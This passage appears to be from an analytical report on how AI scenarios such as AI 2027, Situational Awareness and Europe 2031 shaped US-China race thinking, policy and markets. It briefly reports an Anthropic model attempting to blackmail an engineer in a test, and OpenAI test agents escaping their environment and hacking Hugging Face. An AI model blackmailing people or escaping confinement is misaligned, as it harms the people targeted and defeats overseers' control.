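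People who had read the crisis scenario rated all four outcomes as more likely. On average, they gave mutual inspections of AI laboratories a 28 per cent chance, against 23 in the other group, and a jointly monitored research project 20 per cent, against 13. Perhaps the crisis made them think that governments would see the need to cooperate. But with about 21 people in each group, two or three optimists could produce gaps of this size. Someone hopeful about inspections will probably be hopeful about a joint project too, so the four higher averages are not independent results. In the same exercise, 38 per cent of those who read the scenario, or about eight people, ordered the strike.

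Testing how AI 2027 affects readers would not be especially difficult. Researchers could randomly assign people to read the scenario, a plain summary of its claims, an equally vivid story in which AI progress stalls, or something unrelated. The summary would show whether the story adds anything to the argument, and the stalled-progress story would show whether people simply believe whichever future they have just read about. Participants could also divide a fixed budget between present harms and future catastrophes, which would test whether the scenario distracts people from present harms better than ratings would. The researchers would have to ask again after a month and count the people who gave up halfway through.

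A study would need a large sample to detect a small effect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups, it would need about 175 people in each. In the As-If Machine experiments, support for policies changed by about 0.1 standard deviations after people read a story. Detecting a difference of that size would take nearly 1,600 people in each group.

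Researchers are already running experiments of this kind with videos. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026) is a trial registered in June 2026 with a planned sample of 1,500. Some participants watch an explanation of how technology can replace workers, others watch one of how it can make them more productive, and a control group watches a video about an unrelated idea in economics. Bottan and Preuss have not posted results, and their videos are lessons with no plot. But a researcher could use much the same design to compare a film of AI 2027 with a film in which little happens.

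## Can a story about an AI race help to cause one?

Governments act partly on what they expect other governments to do, so a story that changes their expectations can help cause the events it describes. In the late 1950s, American politicians demanded more missiles to close a missile gap that did not exist. Critics now worry that stories about a race to superintelligence could push China into a race it has not yet joined.

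Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, told one of the most widely read of these stories in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay he published in June 2024. He tells a dominance story in its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, arguing that superintelligence is near, that the first country to get it will gain a decisive advantage, and that China will race for it. His conclusion that the United States must win depends on all three premises.

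### Three premises and a conclusion

Aschenbrenner thought AGI could arrive as soon as 2027, with superintelligence shortly afterwards because AI would speed up AI research. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) puts the chance of AGI in 2027, or even in 2041, at approximately zero. Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, argues that war depends on judgment about goals and values, which computers can't supply because they don't care what happens.

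A supporter of Aschenbrenner could reply that an AI doesn't have to care about a war to find a weakness in an enemy's computers or design a better missile. His record also helps him a little, since Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds his dated forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Lindsay's "approximately zero" is therefore hard to defend, but the date remains very uncertain. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts who gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and add that many people now expect AGI within a decade. A government that expects superintelligence in two years, rather than 20, may think it has no time to negotiate.

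Aschenbrenner supports the second premise with the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a 20- to 30-year lead in military technology destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal speed, a two-year lead would be worth 20 years of ordinary progress, about the lead the coalition had over Iraq, but a two-month lead would be worth only 20 months. He thinks a lead of even a few months might be decisive, but only if it separated roughly human-level AI from something far better.

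Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner imagines sensors that find submarines, mouse-sized drones that sabotage missiles, and factories that make thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods, even ones devised by a superintelligence. Nobody can test either claim today. But Chinese leaders might strike early if they feared losing their deterrent, even if that fear were unfounded. Wohlstetter saw the same danger in vulnerable Soviet forces.

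A lead might also disappear before anyone could use it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems fell from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Test scores are a poor guide to how long a lead would last once AI was doing most of the research in secret. But Aschenbrenner himself says that China could easily steal what American companies know. If he is right, an American lead can't be decisive until those companies are much more secure, which is why he wants them to lock down their laboratories.

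He is least sure about China's plans. "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party), he writes. He still wants the United States to assume China will make an all-out effort. China has added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, so it could power enormous data centres. He also expects its leaders to take AGI seriously once AI companies start earning huge sums.

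This shows what China could do but not what its leaders want. Aschenbrenner can defend the assumption as planning for the worst case, and a government that waited for proof of Chinese intentions might start too late. But some precautions add to the danger, as keeping nuclear forces on high alert did in the Cold War. Better security at AI companies would do little harm if China were not racing, whereas an all-out American race might give China a reason to start.

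Aschenbrenner gives two main reasons why the United States must win the AI race. He fears that nobody could ever remove a dictator who controlled a superintelligence. He also thinks a large lead would leave time for safety, since a country two years ahead, unlike one only two months ahead, could stop for six months to check its AI. He considers a treaty fanciful because either side could break it secretly and be far ahead within months. In the 1980s, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could gain much by building a few more.

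Rendall and colleagues reply that racing carries three risks: the United States could lose, the race could provoke a war, or everyone could lose control of the AI. They doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead to work on safety, and they point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower an American dictator. Aschenbrenner also fears losing control, which is why he wants a long lead instead of a narrow one. But racing doesn't lengthen a lead if the other side speeds up just as much.

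His plan also becomes dangerous just as it starts to work. He would offer China a deal once Chinese leaders knew they could not win. They would then have their strongest reason to attack American data centres, because waiting would leave them permanently weaker. He acknowledges that the incentives to strike first would be "tremendous", but hopes the offer would persuade China not to. Rendall and colleagues think preventive war is less likely while leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction, since neither country would want to attack a nuclear power over something that seemed harmless. By that reasoning, a dominance story becomes more dangerous as more leaders believe it.

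### How fear can make itself come true

Widespread belief that a lead in superintelligence would be decisive doesn't make it so, but whether China races depends partly on what Chinese leaders think Americans are doing.

In political science, securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan, who developed the idea in the 1990s, stressed that it works only if an audience accepts the claim. Aschenbrenner's warning that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" is an attempt at securitisation, whether or not he is right about the danger. Lindsay uses the word more loosely, to describe people exaggerating threats because they profit from the fear.

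In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make other states feel less safe, so they respond in kind, even if no state wants a conflict. AI is especially likely to create this dilemma because a data centre used to design medicines could also be used to design weapons, and foreign analysts can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles. In *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, the research firm Rhodium Group describes American technology controls and China's responses as a "snowball effect". As the United States does more to slow Chinese AI, a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan.

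A simple example shows when a story could tip two states into a race. Each state must choose between restraint and racing without knowing what the other will do. The table shows what one state gains from each combination of choices, and the same figures apply to the other state with the roles reversed.

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

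Racing alone is worse for a state here than mutual restraint because the winner might lose control of its AI or provoke an attack. A state does best by matching its rival's choice, so it has to judge whether the rival is more likely to race or to show restraint.

If *p* is the chance that the rival will restrain itself, restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. A government that puts the chance at 80 per cent expects 3.2 from restraint and 2.8 from racing, so it restrains itself. If a story about a determined rival lowers its estimate to 50 per cent, it expects 2.0 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so it races, even though the rival has done nothing to cause the change.

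The rival now sees the first country racing, so its own best choice is to race too. Each state gets 2 instead of 4. The first government will probably conclude that the story was right, because the rival is racing as predicted. Nobody could easily show that the rival would otherwise have held back.

The result depends heavily on the payoffs. If the payoff for racing alone were 5 instead of 3, racing would be the best choice whatever the rival did, and a story about the rival's intentions would change nothing. This is close to Aschenbrenner's position, because he thinks winning would bring immense power and the chance to set safety rules for everyone. Someone who agrees with him should race even if China shows no interest in AGI. His dispute with Rendall and colleagues is therefore largely about what the winner would gain, so evidence about China can't settle it.

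A dominance story can also change what a government thinks it would gain by racing. Suppose the story raises the expected value of racing alone from 3 to 3.8 but leaves the government 80 per cent confident that its rival will restrain itself. Restraint would then be the better choice only if that confidence were above about 91 per cent, so the government races. The fear of losing control has the opposite effect. If it only lowers the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1, with racing alone still worth 3, restraint becomes the better choice whenever the government is more than 50 per cent confident of its rival's restraint.

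Stories that present a race as inevitable discourage restraint the most, because they leave no chance that the rival will hold back. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) object to treating the future as settled. They compared a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen with one from a group that fears extinction and one from a group concerned with present harms. They argue that all three kinds of story narrow the policies people consider, though one text from each side is a small sample.

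### The race argument in Washington

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race with China to 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officers about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in public money so that his company could keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

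The Transformer article draws on *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a study of technology companies in the AI race debate by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, one of whom wrote the article. It gives many examples of companies citing China to argue for things they wanted anyway. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In its 2025 comments on the government's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to let companies train AI on copyrighted work.

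These examples show that the argument was convenient for the companies, but it could still be true. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund based on his forecasts, and it reportedly grew to more than $1.5 billion. He may have exaggerated to attract investors, or he may have invested because he believed what he wrote. The Transformer article discloses that the publication's main funder, the charity now called Coefficient Giving, also paid for some of the research centres that the article says shaped the Biden administration's fear of China. This funding gives the writer a reason to be less critical, which makes her criticism more credible.

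In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put AGI at the top of its recommendations. Its *2024 Report to Congress* called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It recommended that Congress give the government power to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also recommended that the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in the American defence system, which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders first.

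All 12 commissioners approved the report. One of them, Jacob Helberg, advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to armed forces. The Commission defined AGI as systems that would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence. In its summary, it accused China of seeking "global dominance" in AI, but it listed batteries, aviation and robotics in the same sentence. China wants to lead those industries, but that is a different aim from building a superintelligence before anyone else.

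The Commission made this recommendation five months after Aschenbrenner's essay came out, but the timing is weak evidence that he prompted it. Altman had made the comparison with the Manhattan Project seven years earlier. The comparison is awkward for anyone recommending a race. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because its scientists feared that Germany would get one first. The project continued after American investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and the Soviet Union then built its own.

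In February 2025 the Commission was still promoting the programme, according to Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). Axios reported broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, while neither the administration nor Congress planned much regulation of AI.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the link between these two positions the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country will become safer if it drops safety rules to dominate AI. This belief makes sense only if leads last, rules slow companies down, and speed improves security, and he disputes all three. He is most persuasive about the first, because safety rules are a lot to give up permanently for a lead of a few months. But his figure for the shrinking gap also gives supporters of a race a reason to hurry, since it shows that China is close behind.

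Abiri's second argument, that good rules can speed up innovation, relies heavily on research about environmental regulation, and AI companies may respond to rules differently from car makers. A weaker claim would be enough for his case, however. A country with a six-month lead would still be ahead if safety tests delayed a model by two weeks.

The race argument has been prominent in two fights over AI rules. In 2024 Andreessen's investment firm opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The firm paid for a website that said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it singled out large, expensive models instead of risky uses. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years,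 and supporters said the country would otherwise lose to China. The measure did not become law.

People who agree that there is an AI race disagree about how to win it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants to keep advanced chips away from China. The chip maker Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology abroad, and David Sacks, as President Trump's AI adviser, argued that China should depend on American chips rather than develop its own. The race story can justify either policy, so it alone can't explain which one a government chooses.

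In July 2025 the administration published an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" on its cover. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) observes that it let Nvidia resume selling certain chips to China around the same time. It later allowed sales of more powerful chips under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues see this as evidence that the United States has not consistently raced either. If officials believed that a few months' lead would decide the fate of the free world, they would be unlikely to let Nvidia sell China chips that could help it catch up.

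Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the US plan came out. A Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. This is about the most direct evidence that the American story affects the Chinese debate, but it is one person's remark and doesn't show that any Chinese policy changed.

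### Is China racing?

Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He accepts that some of these actors believe it. Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it wants to reach superintelligence first.

China's main national plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, aims to get factories, hospitals and other businesses to use AI, mainly to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 does say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but this wording is vague, and the Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine,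 electricity and the internet, which made countries richer without giving the first country to have them permanent control over the rest.

Published plans are weak evidence, because a government with a secret AGI programme would be unlikely to announce it. China's use of its computing power is better evidence. An all-out programme would need to concentrate a huge share of the country's best chips in a few places, and Transformer reports no concerted government effort to do so.

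An example with invented figures shows why chips are better evidence than official plans. Suppose an analyst starts with a 30 per cent chance that China has a secret AGI programme. Official plans would omit any mention of AGI 80 per cent of the time if the programme existed and 95 per cent of the time if it did not. Finding no mention of AGI therefore lowers the chance only to about 27 per cent. Suppose also that analysts would miss a concentration of chips 30 per cent of the time if the programme existed, and would correctly report none 95 per cent of the time if it did not. Finding no such concentration would lower the chance from 30 per cent to about 12 per cent.

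The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said their companies want AGI. These companies have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chinese researchers also disagree more than American ones about how to reach AGI. Several prominent Chinese researchers think it will need a body and experience of the physical world, which bigger data centres would not provide.

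China's approach may simply reflect its limited resources. Kwan Yee Ng, who works on AI safety in Beijing, points out that relying entirely on computing power would make little sense for companies with fewer advanced chips and less capital. If so, China might choose differently once it had more chips, and the American export controls that critics blame for the race might be partly responsible for its current restraint. Evidence about China's aims in 2026 would then be a weak guide to its aims in 2030.

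### Rivalry without the story

The United States and China would be rivals even if nobody had written about superintelligence, because they were already arguing about Taiwan and trade. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out and well before Aschenbrenner's essay. But some of the officials behind those controls already believed that advanced AI could give one country lasting dominance, so that idea may have influenced policy before he wrote his version of it.

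The competition between the United States and China over AI is also real. Export rules have split the chip industry in two, according to an interview with Chris McGuire in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, and Chinese companies now make their AI chips in China instead of Taiwan. McGuire thinks total computing power matters most, because a country can partly make up for worse chips by using more of them. Rhodium Group argues in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* that policymakers focus too much on chips, cloud services and models, and too little on the energy and materials behind them. Both countries also want to set technical standards and control supply chains, as Zhang (2026) describes in an article written before that year's summit between their leaders.

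A country can compete for these things without believing that one side will win for good. A country that sells fewer chips than its rival this year can still sell more next year. In Aschenbrenner's story, the country that is behind may never get another chance, so an otherwise cautious leader has a reason to take a desperate risk. Critics have a stronger argument when they attack this idea of a single, final victory than when they imply that Americans invented the competition.

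Some defenders of racing also take the danger of losing control seriously. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by the US Marine Corps University, calls for the "Free World" both to win the race to AGI and to avert the dangers that would remain for any winner. Doing both is difficult because a rival could catch up while the leader works on safety.

Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing safety research, which could reduce this conflict. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods that prevent this. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because a method that makes AI more obedient may also make it more useful to an army, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful.

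A reassuring story can also be wrong. In the two-state example, suppose the rival has an 80 per cent chance of restraining itself, but a frightening story persuades the government that the chance is 50 per cent. The government races and can expect 2.8, which is 0.4 less than the 3.2 it could expect from restraint. If the real chance is 50 per cent and a reassuring story persuades the government that it is 80 per cent, the government restrains itself and loses 0.5. The two losses are about equal as long as neither mistake affects what the rival does.

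If American racing makes the rival race too, the frightened government gets only 2 and loses 1.2. If the rival was always going to race, the reassured government gets nothing and loses 2. A government therefore needs to know whether its rival is reacting to it or following a plan of its own, and neither story provides evidence of that.

Governments could get better evidence by talking to each other and inspecting each other's equipment. In spring 2026 the United States and China were reportedly considering official talks on AI. After Trump met Xi Jinping that September, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for dealing with AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*,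 September 2026).

An incident channel could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not show either country how much computing power the other was using to train AI. The inspections proposed in AI 2040 are meant to reveal this. Without that information, each government would still have to guess whether the other was racing.

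## What have AI scenarios changed in governments and markets?

People have credited AI scenarios with influencing an American vice president, a fall in share prices and a European debate about dependence on foreign technology. Such a link is documented if those who reacted have named the scenario as a reason, or if records from the time show it. It is plausible if the timing and subject fit but something else could also explain the reaction, and unsupported if somebody merely asserts it. It is much easier to document that someone read a scenario than that they acted on it.

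### The vice president and AI 2027

Douthat (2025) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, a *New York Times* podcast episode published on 15 May. Later that month, Douthat interviewed Vice President JD Vance at the American embassy in Rome. *AI #117*, an issue of thezvi's newsletter about AI, reprints part of the conversation. Vance was listing dangers, such as the end of secure bank accounts, when he said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He did not give a title, but he was clearly referring to Kokotajlo and AI 2027.

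Vance had apparently not adopted the timetable of AI 2027, in which AI overtakes people at nearly everything before the end of 2027. He expected "a relatively slow pace of change" in the economy, and he thought AI might let truck drivers sleep more and earn more.

Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He feared that if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. He added that the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI and that he hoped Pope Leo would.

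thezvi was pleased with this answer and read it as openness to a pause that China joined. A gloomier reader could point out that in the race ending of AI 2027, the committee of company and government officials votes to carry on with the Chinese company close behind. Both readings may credit the scenario with too much. Douthat raised the idea of a pause, not Vance, and American politicians were worrying about losing to China long before April 2025. Vance could have given the same answer without reading anything.

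Vance has said that he read AI 2027, but the claim that it affected policy is unsupported. After watching *WarGames*, Reagan asked his top general a question and got an answer a week later. There appears to be no public record of Vance making any request because of AI 2027. The administration's AI Action Plan, published two months after the interview, was about winning the AI race. AI 2027 could have encouraged that goal, since the scenario's Chinese company is close behind the American one, but companies and officials had been making the race argument since 2017.

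Congress is a similar case. At a House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party hearing on 25 June 2025, transcribed in *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the subject was competition with China, but several members asked about losing control of AI. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Jill Tokuda on superintelligence as an existential threat and reports that Nathaniel Moran asked about AI that automates AI research, the development that drives the plot of AI 2027. No one mentions the scenario in the remarks Transformer quotes.

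The members did mention other sources. According to thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a film clip of a "rogue AI army". He announced an AGI Safety Act just after citing a remark by OpenAI's chief scientist about building a bunker before releasing AGI. Neal Dunn asked about a test in which Anthropic's AI tried to blackmail an engineer. Jack Clark of Anthropic testified that powerful AI might be possible by late 2026 or early 2027, so anyone at the hearing who came to expect it in 2027 could have got the date from him. Some members may well have read AI 2027, which makes an influence plausible, but the reasons they gave came from these other sources.

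### The "postponed" apocalypse

In November 2025 Kokotajlo posted that progress seemed somewhat slower than in AI 2027 and that he now expected AGI "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had criticised the scenario from the start, treated this as an admission of defeat in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He wrote that the United States had built its "entire national policy" around an idea with no sound basis. He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, was angry at having been misled.

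If Marcus's claim about national policy is right, AI 2027 is one of the most influential stories ever written. His evidence is that the White House seemed to take its cues from certain podcasts that had welcomed the scenario, and that some of the scenario's talking points had "resonated" in Washington. He does not name a decision that it influenced. If Marcus describes Krishnan's anger correctly, it shows that Krishnan, a White House adviser, had paid attention to the scenario, but not that he had acted on it. Critics have as much reason as admirers to exaggerate a scenario's influence, because its mistakes matter more if a government relied on it.

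Marcus also overstated how far Kokotajlo had moved, writing that the two now agreed AGI would probably not arrive this decade. Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2030, which means he gave AGI roughly even odds of arriving by then.

AI Futures Project replied in January 2026 with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, after newspapers had picked up the story under headlines such as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The group said that it had never been confident about 2027. Several articles had compared its old most likely year with a new median, which made the change look bigger than it was. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when the scenario came out and had moved two years by November 2025. Some articles also presented the output of the project's new model as his forecast, although the model was then using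 his co-author Eli Lifland's assumptions.

The reply is right about the numbers, but the authors helped cause the confusion. They concede that they did not report their old medians very prominently. When the scenario appeared, Astral Codex Ten explained that it still centred on 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's most likely year, "and because it would be annoying to change", but far more people saw the title than read that explanation.

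When a forecast date passes without the predicted event, readers should become less confident in the warning, but often only slightly. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 70 per cent chance by the end of 2031. If 2027 ends without AGI, the chance of its arriving by the end of 2031 falls to 60 per cent. A government that was right to prepare at 70 per cent would have little reason to stop at 60 per cent. If the forecaster had instead given AGI a 95 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027, the miss would be a good reason to distrust the whole method.

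In November 2025 the predicted date had not yet passed. The forecasters had only changed their estimate, and during 2026 they moved it earlier again. If the later date refuted the scenario, the earlier one should have revived it, and neither change is much evidence about whether an AI would deceive its makers. Repeated delays would be more worrying, because if a forecaster adds two years every seven months, the predicted date never arrives. Kokotajlo's record doesn't show this pattern, since his median fell from around 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, and then rose to 2030.

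Officials are unlikely to work through this arithmetic. A minister who told colleagues to prepare for 2027 may look foolish in 2028, whatever the forecast said, and may find it harder to get money to act on the next warning. The year in AI 2027's title probably attracted some readers, but it also made the scenario easy to dismiss. Governments can limit the damage from a missed date by starting with measures that don't depend on it, such as better security at AI companies.

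### The story that moved share prices

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small firm that publishes investment research online, posted "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written with Alap Shah. Fintool's *A Viral Substack Post Is Tanking the Stock Market* (2026) describes it as a fictional dispatch from June 2028.

In the story, AI works as well as its investors hoped, and this causes the crisis. Companies replace office workers, who then spend less. AI agents shop for people and avoid Visa and Mastercard fees. Loans to software companies go bad, a recession follows, and the S&P 500 share index falls 38 per cent from its October 2026 peak. According to *Viral '2028 Global Intelligence Crisis' Report Models Potential AI-Driven S&P 500 Crash* (Turakhiya, 2026), the gains go to the owners of computing power, such as Nvidia, and consumers get little. Digital Today reports that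 the introduction calls the story "a scenario, not a prediction".

On Monday the Dow Jones index fell by more than 800 points. The software firms Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each fell by more than 9 per cent, and IBM fell by 13 per cent, its worst day since 2000 (Small, 2026, *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*). American Express and the investment firms KKR and Blackstone, all of which Citrini had named, also fell. DoorDash, the food delivery company that Citrini had called a "poster child", fell by 6.6 per cent (Newswav, *Doomsday AI report goes viral*).

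Investors had other news that day. According to a column in TheStreet, the financial media spent most of Monday blaming President Trump's efforts to preserve his tariffs. Anthropic announced that its coding tool could modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM computers. Nassim Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*, warned that the rise in AI shares was fragile.

The pattern of losses helps separate these causes. Retailers and Apple were safe havens, according to another column in TheStreet, which named Citrini's report as the primary reason for the selling. Both import much of what they sell, so a scare about tariffs should have hurt them more than a payments company. Fear of AI explains this pattern better, but not all of that fear came from Citrini. Anthropic's announcement is an obvious explanation for IBM's fall. The losses at DoorDash and American Express are better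 evidence of the scenario's influence, because Citrini had just explained how AI could take their business and nothing else in that day's news singled them out.

The link to those two companies is therefore strongly plausible, and closer to being documented than any link between an AI scenario and a government decision. For the market as a whole, Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) says the dip may have been the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". A calmer market might have ignored the post. Investors had already been through several AI scares in a year, and Fortune (2026) reports that an essay by the AI executive Matt Shumer, comparing the moment to the weeks before the pandemic, had drawn 85 million views that month.

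Investors could sell without believing the story. If the future Citrini described would wipe out two-thirds of DoorDash's value, investors who came to think it 10 percentage points more likely would value the shares about 6.7 per cent lower, which is almost exactly how far they fell. Some may have sold without changing their minds, because they expected others to sell.

*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the trading firm Citadel Securities answered the essay within days, saying the real crisis was ignorance of macroeconomics. The essay's plot does have a gap, because a company that cuts its wage bill has higher profits or charges lower prices, and somebody can spend the difference. Spending collapses only if the owners save most of their gains and governments do little to replace the lost wages. The rebuttal is itself a documented effect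 of the story, since a large trading firm thought a piece of fiction worth answering.

### Europe 2031

In June 2026, Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues published *Europe 2031*, an 18,000-word story about what they call Europe's "slide into irrelevance". They wanted to "shake the continent into action" and said the story was not meant as a prediction. Such a warning is normative under the definitions used for Kahn's scenarios.

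The story starts with the release of a cheap Chinese AI model in January 2025. European leaders misjudge how fast AI will improve, how large its effects will be and how easily they can catch up. Caroline, a Brussels official, fails to persuade her colleagues to invest. American companies come to control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power. By March 2031, Europe depends on American AI and Chinese robots and has little control over its own future.

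The eight authors include researchers, think-tank staff and investors. *Europe 2031*, a post by co-author dadalogue, says the group has advised European leaders, helped write national AI strategies, and built and funded AI systems, and that they have "no interest in hype". People who fund AI companies could gain from a European spending programme, which is a reason to look closely at the proposals, though it does not make the argument wrong.

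They want Europe to relax the rules on building data centres and to let companies such as Amazon and Microsoft own some of them. One co-author, Alex Petropoulos, argues in ARY News' *Europe's viral doomsday scenario explained* that the world can build only so many data centres a year, so any that Europe does not attract will go elsewhere. The scenario's target is for Europe to have 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power by 2031. The blogger frederike calculates that this would take 55 gigawatts, or about 480 terawatt-hours a year, more electricity than Germany used in 2024.

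Critics said the proposed remedy would make the problem worse. In The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, objected to copying the American model on safety grounds. According to von Thun, American-owned data centres would also deepen the dependence that the story warns about. Science Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* reports the authors' answer that Europe must accept "ugly trade-offs" to gain leverage. A data centre on European soil gives a government something to regulate or tax, but it gives less control if the US government can tell the owner what to do.

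Gizmodo's *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral* relays a *Guardian* report that members of the European Parliament had read the story and that it had informed unofficial talks between Britain and Germany. This is reasonable, though second-hand, evidence that officials noticed the story, but no law or budget has been traced to it.

The story's timing makes it hard to tell whether it influenced governments. According to Tech Defused, the Trump administration blocked "foreign nationals" from using Anthropic's Fable, one of the most advanced AI models, the day after the story came out. A European minister who began to worry about dependence on American AI that week might have been reacting to the story or just to the news.

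### Is the genre bad for the world?

A Gizmodo writer who once published a book of hypothetical scenarios considers the influence of these documents harmful. He argues that authors in this genre pick an apocalyptic ending and work backwards, keeping only the steps that lead to it, and that readers take the result for a prediction even when the author denies it. He told his own readers not to base decisions on his book, but some still asked him for advice.

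His second point fits what happened to Citrini, whose disclaimer did not prevent the selling. His first point is less fair to *AI 2027*, which describes itself as written forwards. It fits *Europe 2031* better, because that scenario sets out to show the harm inaction would do. A story that works backwards can still be useful if each step could really happen, but the number of its steps that lead to disaster is not evidence of how likely disaster is.

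Von Thun also complains that the emotional tone leads readers to accept debatable premises. He opened his reply with a scenario to show that the same technique can support very different conclusions.

Even Gizmodo's writer grants that such stories can "clear away mental fog" about things people discuss without thinking them through. Kokotajlo goes further in an interview with Lawfare. The test behind Plan A is to work out in detail how a policy would succeed, and he would apply it even to people who have no plan and expect to muddle through. He suggests that AI 2027 may be what muddling through looks like. The test gives officials a good reason to write scenarios about their own plans, but it is a weaker defence of publishing one frightening story to millions of people who have no plan to test.

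### After the July attack

By spring 2026, lawmakers already had real events to consider as well as scenarios. An article republished by Rep. Min's office describes a meeting at which members of Congress worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at hacking that the company limited who could use it. In June President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary tests of advanced models, and two representatives released a draft bill that would require outside audits. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* compares parts of the bill to existing state laws, which are a more obvious source for the bill than any scenario.

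In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their confined environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Officials who feared AI agents conspiring against people could then point to a real company that such agents had hacked, instead of relying mostly on laboratory tests, arguments and fiction.

News reports mostly trace the alarm that followed to events and to people inside the industry. Sanger and Volz's *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* begins with the escaped agents, then describes a letter from more than 1,300 computer scientists, the public resignation of an Anthropic engineer and an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The L.A. Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026) gives a similar list and adds that John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, was working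 with Democrats on a bill about catastrophic risks.

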